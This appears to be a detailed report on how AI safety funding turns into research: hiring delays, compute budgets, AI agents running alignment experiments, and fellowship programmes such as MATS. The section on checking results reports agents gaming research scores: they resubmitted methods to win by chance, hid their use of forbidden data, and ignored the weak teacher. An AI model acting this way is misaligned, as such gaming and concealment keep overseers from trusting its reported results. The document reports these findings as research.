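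Hiring can also take more than one round. King's first advertised the Open Philanthropy job on 3 October 2025, with interviews in late November, and advertised again on 4 March 2026. Both contracts ended on 31 October 2027, so someone who started in May would have had 18 months, compared with 22 for someone who started in January. The first search may not have failed, since the second advertisement may have been for an additional post. But the top of the salary range had risen from £58,426 to £63,350, which suggests that King's wanted to attract more experienced candidates.

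Groups can save time by using people they already have. The King's project included a doctoral student from the lead academic's laboratory, who could presumably begin before the postdoc arrived. A funder that wants results within a year should prefer teams like this, because they don't have to wait for an admissions round. The project may displace some of the student's other work.

### Proposals that go out of date

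Someone who applied to the Alignment Project at the deadline and hired a postdoc to start on 1 September 2026 would have waited almost a year after describing the research for a new person to do it. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy expected a new AI system to become the most capable in history perhaps several times that year, weeks or months apart. If a new leading model comes out every three months, about four will have come out between September 2025, when the proposal was written, and the following September.

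How much this matters depends on the research. A study of how one model behaves under test may be of little interest once the developer has replaced that model. When UK AISI announced the awards, it warned that methods that work on today's models may not work in the future. The ELLIS team plans to publish benchmarks and ways of detecting test awareness, which other researchers could try on newer models. Mathematical work such as the LSE's should last longer because a valid proof stays valid, but its assumptions can become outdated. The King's project, for example, models the imperfect rationality of AI agents, and future agents may make different mistakes.

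Funders can leave room for changes of plan. The University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety*, which Coefficient Giving funds, sets out only the first 18 months of work. After that, the student, the supervisor and Coefficient Giving decide together what to investigate. This seems to suit a doctorate in a fast-moving subject better than a four-year plan would, but it also gives the funder an unusual say in the student's research.

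Annual gifts like those from Schmidt Sciences also let a funder respond to new models, but they make jobs less secure. A team doesn't automatically benefit from changing direction, because Schmidt Sciences bases the next year's money on progress towards the goals in the original proposal. A team whose research question is outdated would be wise to agree on a new one with the funder before writing its annual report.

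### Are universities still worth funding?

Independent institutes avoid some of these delays. They don't have to wait for an annual intake of doctoral students, and a general grant lets them move staff to a new project at once. American non-profits also tend to get their money from Coefficient Giving several weeks sooner than universities do.

It is harder to tell whether institutes also spend the money faster. The difference in payment times is small compared with the months that hiring takes, and institutes face the same shortage of experienced researchers as everyone else. The ELLIS Institute's grant covers ten researcher-years, but two of the three academics leading the work had joined only in September and October 2025, so its groups were also still new.

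The strongest reason to fund universities is that they have senior people whom AI safety organisations would struggle to hire. The first Alignment Project awards went to projects led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, and by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. They are unlikely to leave their posts for a small non-profit, but a grant can pay for junior researchers to work with them while the university keeps paying most or all of the professors' salaries.

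University researchers also cost relatively little to employ. Anthropic's lowest advertised salary for alignment researchers is at least four times what King's offered its mechanism-design postdoc. Low pay lets a grant fund more researchers if good people accept it, but it may also explain why some posts are hard to fill.

Tenured academics can criticise AI companies without risking their main income, although a research grant may weaken that independence. AI companies help fund the Alignment Project, and UK AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the funder. A university that wants to protect its researchers should get the publication terms in writing before it hires anyone.

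Training takes the longest to produce results. A student who starts in October 2026 won't normally finish until 2030, and may need more experience before leading a group. If AI systems take over much of the research before then, some of that training will have come too late. But unlike a fellowship of a few months, a doctorate gives people several years to see projects through under one supervisor. That seems to be how they acquire research judgement, as discussed in the previous section.

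Paying for whole doctorates in advance would remove much of the mismatch. At £35,000 a year, funding 100 students for four years would cost £14 million, a small sum for Coefficient Giving. Universities would need to know about the funding by the autumn to recruit for the following October, so the funder would have to keep to its timetable, which the Alignment Project didn't do. Enough supervisors may be willing to take part, since the Alignment Project's first round drew applications from 466 institutions, but many would have little more experience of AI safety than their students.

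## Can money buy computing power and AI labour instead of people?

A funder can rent a thousand GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, without advertising a job or waiting for the next academic year. Extra computing power clearly helps researchers who have a salary but can't afford to run experiments. It is less clear whether it can make up for a shortage of researchers, but AI agents that propose and run experiments themselves have made that a serious possibility.

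### What different kinds of research need

Theoretical research needs the least computing power. A researcher can use a laptop to study mathematically why models generalise well in some situations and badly in others. Costs rise if the researcher uses AI models to search for proofs, because developers charge for each token (a piece of text) that a model reads or writes.

Research on a model's internals requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and enough GPU memory to hold them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 2 billion weights needs 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming card. A model with 72 billion weights needs 144 gigabytes, slightly more than the 141 on an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. A researcher therefore needs two H200s to load the larger model, and additional memory to record what happens inside it.

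Researchers can test a model's behaviour without their own GPUs if the developer sells access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. At an average price of $10 per million tokens, a test with 1,000 scenarios that each use 50,000 tokens would cost $500 to run once. Running it five times on each of 20 models would cost $50,000. Scenarios in which an agent works for hours cost far more.

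Training experiments vary most in cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) trained small open models to behave better. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one H200, which would cost $2 if an H200 rents for $4 an hour. Changing a model's basic design is much more expensive because the researcher has to train a new model from scratch. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy set a high bar for this and some other topics, and it wanted projects of this kind to build something at least as good as Pythia, a family of small open models.

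### A budget for one project

Suppose two researchers spend a year developing ways to make small models more honest. Each costs $300,000, as in the first section's example. They rent eight H200s and use them about half the time, at the same assumed price of $4 an hour. They also run five AI agents for 2,000 hours each. Chen and colleagues put the API cost of one agent at roughly $4 an hour.

| Item | Amount | Cost | Share of budget |
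|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2 people for a year | $600,000 | 75% |
| GPUs | 35,000 hours | $140,000 | 17.5% |
| AI agents | 10,000 hours | $40,000 | 5% |
| Tests on commercial models | – | $20,000 | 2.5% |
| Total | | $800,000 | 100% |

Compute is a quarter of this budget. If GPU prices doubled, compute's share would rise to 36%. If the researchers were postdocs costing about $100,000 each, compute would be half the budget, even though the project used the same amount. Two theorists on the higher pay who needed only $20,000 of model access would spend about 3% of their budget on compute.

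The example works out at $100,000 of compute per researcher. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would spend $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Ordinary compute budgets are therefore too small to use up the new money unless the number of researchers grows.

### Does a lack of compute hold researchers back?

Many researchers outside industry can't do advanced safety research because large models are expensive and awkward to run, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*. The organisation offers free use of 80 A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. If 20 projects shared them equally, each would have four, which is plenty for experiments on small models but not enough to train anything close to a leading one.

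Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) also offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's service for training models, for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The full amount would cover a quarter of the compute in the example budget. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines compute with grants and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. It gives priority to people who will take part in person, so it is less useful to a professor who teaches elsewhere. Its latest deadline was 31 October 2026.

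These offers suggest that the need is real, although an organisation that runs a free cluster has some reason to stress it. A lot of useful work needs very little hardware. Chen and colleagues did most of their experiments on models with 2 to 7 billion weights. But to test whether their methods worked on larger models, in one experiment they ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 72 billion. A group that can afford only small models can't run that kind of test.

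When a lack of compute stops a funded researcher from working, it is cheap to fix. A researcher who costs $300,000 a year costs $25,000 a month, enough to rent eight H200s day and night for that month at $4 per GPU-hour. Leaving compute out of a grant is therefore a false economy if the researcher has to wait for a shared machine and has no other work to do in the meantime. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered quick grants for model access that could also pay for cloud computing, which suited people in this position.

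Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to budget for more compute, but it also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. This suggests that compute isn't the main limit on most projects. A bigger compute budget still lets each researcher try more ideas, until they can run every experiment they have time to design and interpret. Beyond that point, more compute helps only if AI does some of the designing and interpreting.

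### Models that no grant can buy

Some of the most relevant models aren't for sale. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used AI agents to train an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had the company's usual alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems they studied. An outside group couldn't have repeated the experiment with any amount of grant money, because Anthropic doesn't sell unfinished models or the weights of finished ones.

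Outsiders may also have to wait for the best research tools. Anthropic used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find new attacks on encryption methods, which it published in July 2026. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) described the model as still unreleased. Anthropic had reason to be careful, since the model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried it on. A safety researcher willing to pay full price would also need the developer to trust them with a tool that would be valuable to criminals.

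Outside researchers can sometimes get early access to a model through an agreement with its developer, but the agreement may limit what they can publish, and the developer can refuse to renew it. A funder might help by paying for secure offices or for lawyers to negotiate. If the developer still refuses access, the researchers have to use an older model, and their findings may not hold for the model that worries them most.

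### AI agents as researchers

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher and a team of AI agents found a weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard that would resist quantum computers, and had already survived two years of expert review. The weakness is a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that effectively halves the strength of its keys. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸.

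Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in API costs, enough to employ a researcher on $300,000 a year for four months. The researcher who worked with the AI agents had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in lattices, the area of mathematics that HAWK depends on. Most of the researcher's input was project management, such as advising the agents on how to keep track of ideas. This suggests that an AI model can supply specialist knowledge that a funder would otherwise have to hire someone for.

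Wen, Qiu and colleagues have now tried the same thing in alignment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for humans supervising an AI system more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work, including model training.

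Chen and colleagues tested AI agents on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and received a score on several tests. It then shared the result for the other agents to build on. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours designing a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

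The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the comparison as evidence for dividing the work, with humans choosing or building the tests, agents searching for methods, and humans refining the best ones. They also found that giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve the results.

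The low price is more striking. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each adds $300 at the assumed GPU price, bringing the total to about $1,300 before scoring costs. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a single untested idea from one of them could cost $1,200. But work this cheap doesn't absorb much money. To spend $10 million on it, a funder would need almost 8,000 problems of this size, each with tests good enough to show whether a method had worked.

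Resolution, the alignment organisation to which Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million, wants teams of researchers to work on alignment theory and careful experiments with a lot of help from AI models. The money will pay for people, tokens and GPUs, but not for large training runs. Coefficient Giving committed $108 million outright. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs, so even the field's most ambitious plan to use AI labour still depends partly on finding people.

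### Who checks the results?

If AI agents could do research without taking up anyone's time, a shortage of people would matter much less. Evidence from other sciences suggests that AI moves the shortage to a later stage of research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to an interview with Codreanu (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). The scientists also spent a lot of time verifying AI output.

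If all 1,100 people in McAleese's count of the AI safety field saved seven hours of a 40-hour week, the field would gain the equivalent of about 190 full-time staff without hiring anyone. However, the scientists estimated their own savings, and the study came from Google, which sells AI models. Part of the backlog comes from physical experiments, which AI speeds up much less. Safety researchers still have to check their ideas, but they mostly work on computers and don't have to wait for cells to grow, so they should be able to run tests faster than biologists can.

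Scientists already check AI's work often. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that they asked it to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests. They did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, which is when a junior researcher is least able to help.

Checking can take longer than the research itself. Besides the attack on HAWK, Anthropic's agents improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Working almost entirely on their own, they found the improved attack in a week, again using about $100,000 of API time. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct, though they weren't cryptographers and experts might have been quicker. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because anyone can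 run it as a program to see whether it works.

Suppose AI labour could produce research results for $100,000 each, and each result took two people a month to check. If 500 researchers spent half their time checking, they could check 1,500 results a year, and funders could spend $150 million on AI labour. That would greatly increase how much funding the field could absorb, but the number of people available to check results would still limit it. The increase also depends on AI labour staying expensive. If each result cost only $10,000, the researchers could still check only 1,500 a year, and the total cost would fall to $15 million. The field would get the same amount of research for less money, which is good for safety but leaves funders with more money still to spend.

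### Why safety research is hard to check

A computer can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run code to see what it does, but safety researchers often want to know something that nobody can test directly, such as whether a model would behave well if it had the chance to cause serious harm. They can't give it that chance just to find out, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real situation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such work "fuzzy" because it has no clear standard of success, and argues that human judgement about some of it is wrong in systematic ways.

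In the study by Wen and colleagues, a computer measured whether the agents had raised the score, so no person had to judge. But one of the agents' best methods made no significant difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. It also says that the company chose this problem because it was unusually easy to automate, and that most alignment problems aren't as neat.

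Agents also cheat. One of Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden data. These are only the cases the researchers caught. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be ones that human reviewers don't notice.

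Doing more studies doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose ten studies test whether a model is safe, and each has a 50% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which makes them all miss the danger. The chance that all ten miss it rises to about one in ten. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they are more likely than ten separate research groups to make the same mistake. A funder who paid for ten times as many AI studies could become much more confident without being much better informed.

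In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a company might release a dangerous model based on a wrong result before anyone finds the error.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, now leads Resolution, so he evidently doesn't think the problem makes automation hopeless. Resolution argues that theory offers more ways to check whether an answer is right than experiments that just try to raise a score. For example, a computer can confirm that a proof is valid. But someone still has to decide whether the proof's assumptions describe real AI systems, which again requires judgement.

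AI models may help with the checking as well. A model could break a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer reliably, or two models could argue opposite sides so that a human only has to settle the point on which they disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think existing versions of these methods don't yet deal with pieces of evidence that share the same flaws. They suggest testing better versions on finished research projects that an AI model hasn't seen and where people already know the answer. A funder could pay for these tests now, and if the methods worked, each researcher could safely oversee more AI labour.

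For now, the scarce skill is designing good tests. Wen and colleagues think this is replacing coming up with ideas and trying them out as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, says that designing measures is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research, and expects agents to automate the rest more easily. The people who can design good tests are mostly experienced researchers, who are already in short supply and who get more out of AI tools than their juniors do. Bowkis and colleagues expect that, as agents take over more of the research, human researchers will become more like a funding body judging the results of its grants. Funders already struggle to find enough people who can judge research results.

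## Do fellowships relieve the shortage?

Fellowships have become the usual way into AI safety research for people without a job in the field. MATS runs the largest programme and is more open about its results than most, so it is the best one to study to see how fellowships work.

### From application to job

MATS chooses its fellows months before they start. For the cohort that begins on 19 January 2027, it closed applications on 6 September 2026 and planned to make offers by mid-November, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Applicants first answer written questions and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to run experiments may also have to take a coding test lasting three to five hours. Applicants who advance then apply to particular mentors, who often interview them or set a trial task. Mentors and applicants rank each other, and a matching process gives each successful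 applicant a single offer.

In MATS's summer 2026 round, 2,203 people applied and 804 reached the mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS made 126 offers, an admission rate of 5.7%, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of that round.

An AI model scored the applications before the mentors saw them. For applicants who wanted to run experiments, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. But MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the mentors' topics. Someone with 90 for research and 80 for the other two would score 85 if their past work was directly relevant and 67 if it was distant. The penalty makes sense for a mentor who wants results in 12 weeks, but it works against the experienced outsiders the field most needs.

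During the programme, a fellow meets the mentor for at least an hour a week and usually meets a research manager weekly too. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026) describes teams of three or four managers, each team supporting 20 to 64 fellows. In a team of four, each manager would have 5 to 16 fellows.

About three-quarters of fellows then stay on for an extension of 6 to 12 months, Kidd told Cognitive Revolution. MATS offers the extension to people with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and accepts about 80% of those who apply. Someone who applied in September 2026 may therefore not look for a permanent job until October 2027 or even April 2028. By then they may have a published paper and a reference from a well-known researcher.

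### Three programmes compared

Anthropic runs its own programme, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs one called Astra. The table compares the terms MATS announced for January 2027 with Anthropic's for 2026 and those listed in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, plus extension | 4 months | 5 months |
| Pay | $1,600 a week | $3,850 a week | $8,400 a month (about $1,940 a week) |
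| Compute | Up to $16,000 a month for technical research, $8,000 for other work | About $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month for empirical research |
| Intake | About 120 in summer 2026 | – | – |
| Mentors | About 100, from many organisations | Anthropic researchers | 45 named, from non-profits, AI companies and funders |

Anthropic pays fellows 2.4 times as much as MATS does, although MATS also provides housing and weekday meals. Kidd put Anthropic's admission rate at around 2%. Anthropic's programme no longer deals only with safety: fellows now join one of five workstreams, which include reinforcement learning and machine learning systems, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Counting every fellow as a safety researcher would therefore overstate what the programme adds to the field.

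The programmes also draw on many of the same mentors. MATS mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, among others, and Astra's list includes people from three of those four. Some of these mentors also take fellows through a programme their own company runs with Constellation. OpenAI has launched a safety fellowship too, with desks at Constellation. A new programme may therefore add places and money without adding many mentors.

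### How many fellows are there?

MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22. By April 2024 it had supported 213 fellows and 47 mentors over five programmes, according to *Insights from two years of AI safety field-building at MATS*. By August 2026 it had 631 alumni. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. If each were as large as the summer cohort, it would train about 360 people a year.

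MATS has become harder to get into. In an older comment, Kidd put the admission rate at about 15% and said that many of the people MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. In January 2026, Kidd said MATS admitted 4% or 5% of everyone who filled in the first form, and about 7% of those who went on to apply to mentors.

One estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 AI safety research fellowships would be completed that year. This counts people more than once if they do more than one fellowship. The estimate is also hard to check, because the person who made it was studying the programmes' numbers and admission rates but hadn't yet published the figures behind it.

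Even so, the number of fellows is large relative to the field. Kidd thinks AI safety has between 2,000 and 4,000 full-time equivalents, well above McAleese's count. At 25% annual growth, a field of 4,000 would add 1,000 jobs in a year, and a field of 1,400 would add 350. But if 80% of the year's fellows stayed in the field, as the best-known programmes report, 1,600 to 2,000 people would need work. Some would replace people who leave, and others would start a doctorate or live on a research grant. The figures are still hard to reconcile unless many fellows do more than one fellowship or the smaller programmes place a far smaller share of their fellows than the best-known ones.

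### Do fellows stay in the field?

MATS says that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety and that 10% have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. A year earlier, it said that 80% of those who had finished before 2025 worked in the field. If that share hasn't changed, fewer than 75% of the 2025 graduates work in AI safety. The 2025 graduates have had less time to find jobs, so the difference may shrink.

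"Working in AI safety" includes independent research as well as employment. Kidd described the 80% as people with permanent jobs, but then said that some were independent researchers living on grants. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research. Those with a job or internship made up 49% of all respondents, and those working independently made up 29%. Someone on a six-month grant may do excellent research, but no organisation has yet committed to employing and supervising them.

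The survey also had a low response rate, with only 72 MATS alumni (46%) responding. The true share doing alignment research could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but alumni whose careers have gone well were probably more likely to respond, which would inflate the survey's figure. MATS has also looked up alumni's jobs in public sources, which should make its later figures more complete.

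Results for a smaller group depend heavily on what counts as working on AI safety. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 61% of fellows who had done the extension were working full time on AI safety within five months. That 61% consists of independent researchers (33% of the group), PhD students (22%) and people at technical safety organisations (only 6%). Another 17% of the group had no job. The percentages fit a group of 18, in which 6% would be one person. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

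In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay used 647 LinkedIn profiles to compare nine programmes. About 80% of these alumni still worked in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Clay warns that the 80% came from a quick exercise with AI tools and personal judgement, and later said it used no formal definition of working in AI safety. The figure may also be too high because people who leave a field have less reason to list its fellowships. Clay thinks the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. If only half of the missing alumni had stayed, the share for all alumni would be 60% to 65%.

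Clay's count of repeat fellowships is more reliable, because it only requires checking whether a profile lists another one. About 11% of the alumni did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 7% at MATS and highest, at 20%, at ERA, a programme in Cambridge. Kidd thinks this is no worse than a student doing several internships. But someone who does two fellowships fills two places and adds only one potential employee to the field.

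The number of fellows who join AI companies is harder to establish. MATS reports that more than 200 of its pre-2025 alumni work at well-known organisations, but its list mixes companies with non-profits and government institutes. Anthropic has hired more than 40% of its first cohort full time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. Clay estimated that about 30 people in the nine-programme sample, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. A funder might reasonably count fellows who join the companies' safety teams as a success and these 30 as a loss, though some of the 30 may move to safety work later.

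### Would they have come anyway?

None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done without a fellowship. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Many people that keen would have tried to enter the field anyway, though they might not have found jobs.

When alumni were asked about their publications, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. MATS combines the two answers, so the figure doesn't show how many said "probably". Another 10% said the programme had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. One respondent said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wouldn't exist without MATS. If so, that may matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, because Apollo has since hired other people.

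*Where do MATS alumni go?*, a later survey, reports that 32 respondents said MATS had helped their careers by improving their research skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by providing a mentor's reference. The respondents were probably the more successful alumni, but their answers still suggest that a fellowship partly certifies talent. This helps employers who have no time to assess strangers, but it adds a researcher to the field only if the employer would otherwise have left the job empty or hired someone worse.

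Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would be a better test. An evaluation specialist looked at 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 and found that none had published such a comparison. MATS could easily make one. In summer 2026, its mentors ranked 63 people just below the 126 who got offers, and it put those 63 on a waiting list. If 75% of those with offers and 70% of those on the waiting list were working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme would have moved few people into the field.

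A single cohort would reliably reveal only a large gap of around 20 percentage points, so programmes would have to pool their results. Some waiting-list candidates will also do another fellowship, which would make MATS look less useful than it is. People who run fellowships object that this test compares people near the cut-off, while a few exceptional fellows may produce most of the benefit. That is a fair point about total benefit, but the exceptional fellows are also the ones who would most likely have entered the field without a fellowship.

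### What does an additional researcher cost?

The published terms cover only part of what a fellow costs. The illustration below uses MATS's stipend and assumes the fellow uses half of a $24,000 compute budget. The research manager earns $180,000 a year, the middle of MATS's range for senior managers, and looks after ten fellows in each of three cohorts. The figures for housing, travel, offices and other staff are guesses. Three-quarters of fellows take a six-month extension that costs $16,000 a month, including MATS's stipend of $7,680.

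| Item | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|
| Stipend for 12 weeks | $19,200 |
| Compute | $12,000 |
| Housing, meals and travel | $15,000 |
| Research manager | $6,000 |
| Offices, selection and other staff | $20,000 |
| Extension, averaged over all fellows | $72,000 |
| Total | $144,200 |

A cohort of 100 would cost about $14.4 million. Suppose 75 of them end up working in AI safety, in line with MATS's latest figure. If 30 of the 75 would have entered the field anyway, the programme has added 45 researchers at $320,000 each, a little more than the cost of employing a researcher for a year in the earlier examples. If 65 would have entered anyway, it has added only ten, at $1.4 million each. We can't tell from the existing evidence which case is closer to the truth. Either cost per researcher would double if half of the additional researchers took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise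 have filled.

But fellows also do research while they train. The 100 fellows in this example would do about 60 years of work in total, at roughly $240,000 per year of work. If that work is worth paying for by itself, the training adds almost no cost. The retrospective on the spring 2024 extension found that 75% of the fellows had published their results in some form, from conference papers to blog posts and code. Getting people into jobs sooner is also valuable, and MATS regards it as its main purpose. If the 65 who would have entered the field anyway arrive six months earlier, the field gains another 32 years of work.

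Fellowships can absorb more money without training more people. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget for summer 2026. For January 2027, the stipend is $19,200 and even the smaller compute budget is about $24,000. For a cohort of 120 fellows, the increase comes to about $1.9 million. Some of it may go unused, since Kidd had said that most fellows didn't spend anywhere near the old compute budget, although AI agents could raise their compute use.

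### After the fellowship

Fellowships have largely ended the shortage of junior people who want to do AI safety research and have some experience of it, but these people still need supervision. If 2,250 fellows each need two hours of a mentor's time a week for 12 weeks, they use 54,000 hours a year, about as much as 30 people working full time. That is manageable if 300 mentors each spend a tenth of their working year on it. But if 1,000 of the fellows then get jobs and need the same two hours a week for 46 weeks, their employers must find another 92,000 hours, much of it from the same senior researchers.

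Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that mentor applications were growing by about 50% a year, twice as fast as the field. With about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026, MATS could in principle expand by asking each mentor to take two people. However, alumni in the 2024 survey got less from mentors who had little time or experience, so a programme that stretches its mentors risks becoming less worthwhile. About 82% of the alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of it, compared with 72% for mentorship, and a larger cohort provides more peers without taking up senior researchers' time.

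*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* says that programmes have far more applicants than they can accept, yet several fellowships reportedly leave places unfilled. A shortage of good mentors may help explain this. Another possible reason is that too few applicants meet a programme's bar, even when hundreds apply. Some programmes probably set that bar too high, given how poorly selection tests predict later performance.

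Employers told MATS that three months was too short to identify an independent researcher. Longer programmes help, because a fellow who completes a six-month extension has worked for nearly nine months, long enough to show how they cope when a first idea fails. But their mentor has to supervise them for three times as long before any employer takes over.

Some fellows do become supervisors. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, and their scenario about the near future of AI became *AI 2027*. They later co-founded the AI Futures Project, and both now mentor Astra fellows. Another former fellow, Aryan Bhatt, runs a team at Redwood Research and is also listed as an Astra mentor. Constellation chose to publish these success stories, but they show that a fellowship can eventually make up for some of the senior researchers' time it uses.

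### Programmes for people with experience

A programme for senior entrants could add supervisors sooner. In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months for people with a substantial body of research. Its Bridge track is for researchers from neighbouring fields, such as machine learning professors on sabbatical. The Anchor track offers two-year staff posts as an alternative to a PhD or postdoc, and the Incubation track supports people starting a new organisation or line of research. MATS will take up to 30 residents a year. The first are due to start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

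There seems to be a real need for residencies. One experienced applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. A residency could give someone like that an income while they build a record that AI safety employers recognise. Constellation also runs an incubator and a visiting fellowship for people who already have full-time AI safety experience or a strong proposal.

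Fellowships offer less to people who want to manage research or give out grants. MATS launched a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and the track's first fellows finished only on 4 December. Future grantmakers can work with Coefficient Giving's staff through MATS or Astra. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors on Astra's list, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, so the fellowship takes up grantmakers' time as well as researchers'. That time may be well spent if some fellows become grantmakers, but Constellation names no funder among the employers of its first Astra cohort.

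A few dozen senior people could make the field grow much faster. In the earlier example, 100 supervisors trained 40 more in three years, which is growth of 12% a year. If 20 of each year's 30 residents were ready to supervise, the field would gain another 60 supervisors over the same period, and growth would rise to 26% a year. At $300,000 a year for two years, 30 residents would cost $18 million, or $900,000 for each new supervisor. The fellowship in the cost example would come to $1.4 million for each new supervisor if one fellow in ten later becomes one, and it takes longer to produce them. The comparison depends on the residency attracting people who wouldn't otherwise have moved into AI safety, and MATS won't make its first offers until late December.

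## Do bundled support and larger grants let the field take in more?

A fellow with a good research idea needs more than a salary to carry it out. They may need GPUs, an experienced colleague to discuss results with, and someone to handle contracts and payroll. A plain grant can pay for all of these, but the researcher still has to find them. Funders have tried to help by supplying some of these themselves, or by giving a large sum to one organisation that can provide them all in-house.

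When several inputs are scarce, supplying only one may achieve very little. Suppose 100 funded projects each need compute and an adviser. Sixty teams can already get compute, but only 50 teams have an adviser, all of them among those 60. Money alone therefore lets 50 projects start. Giving every team compute would not raise that number, because the other 50 would still lack an adviser. Ten more could start if the funder gave every team an adviser, but it would have to provide both for all 100 to start.

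Bundling support with a grant works only if the funder can obtain inputs such as compute and advice more easily than the researchers can. That is often true of compute, since cloud companies donate credits. It is less clear for advice, because most people who could advise a project could also run one.

### What the Alignment Project offered

The Alignment Project is the field's main example of bundled support. UK AISI could give a team a grant of up to £1 million, cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and advice from an alignment researcher throughout its work. Alignment start-ups could also receive private investment, which the UK government counted among the project's "market incentives".

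One of the Stanford projects needs several of these things at once. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Their optimisers should behave according to a known probability distribution. The researchers plan to test them at a meaningful scale, which requires compute, and to study whether they can steer models towards safer behaviour, which requires some knowledge of alignment.

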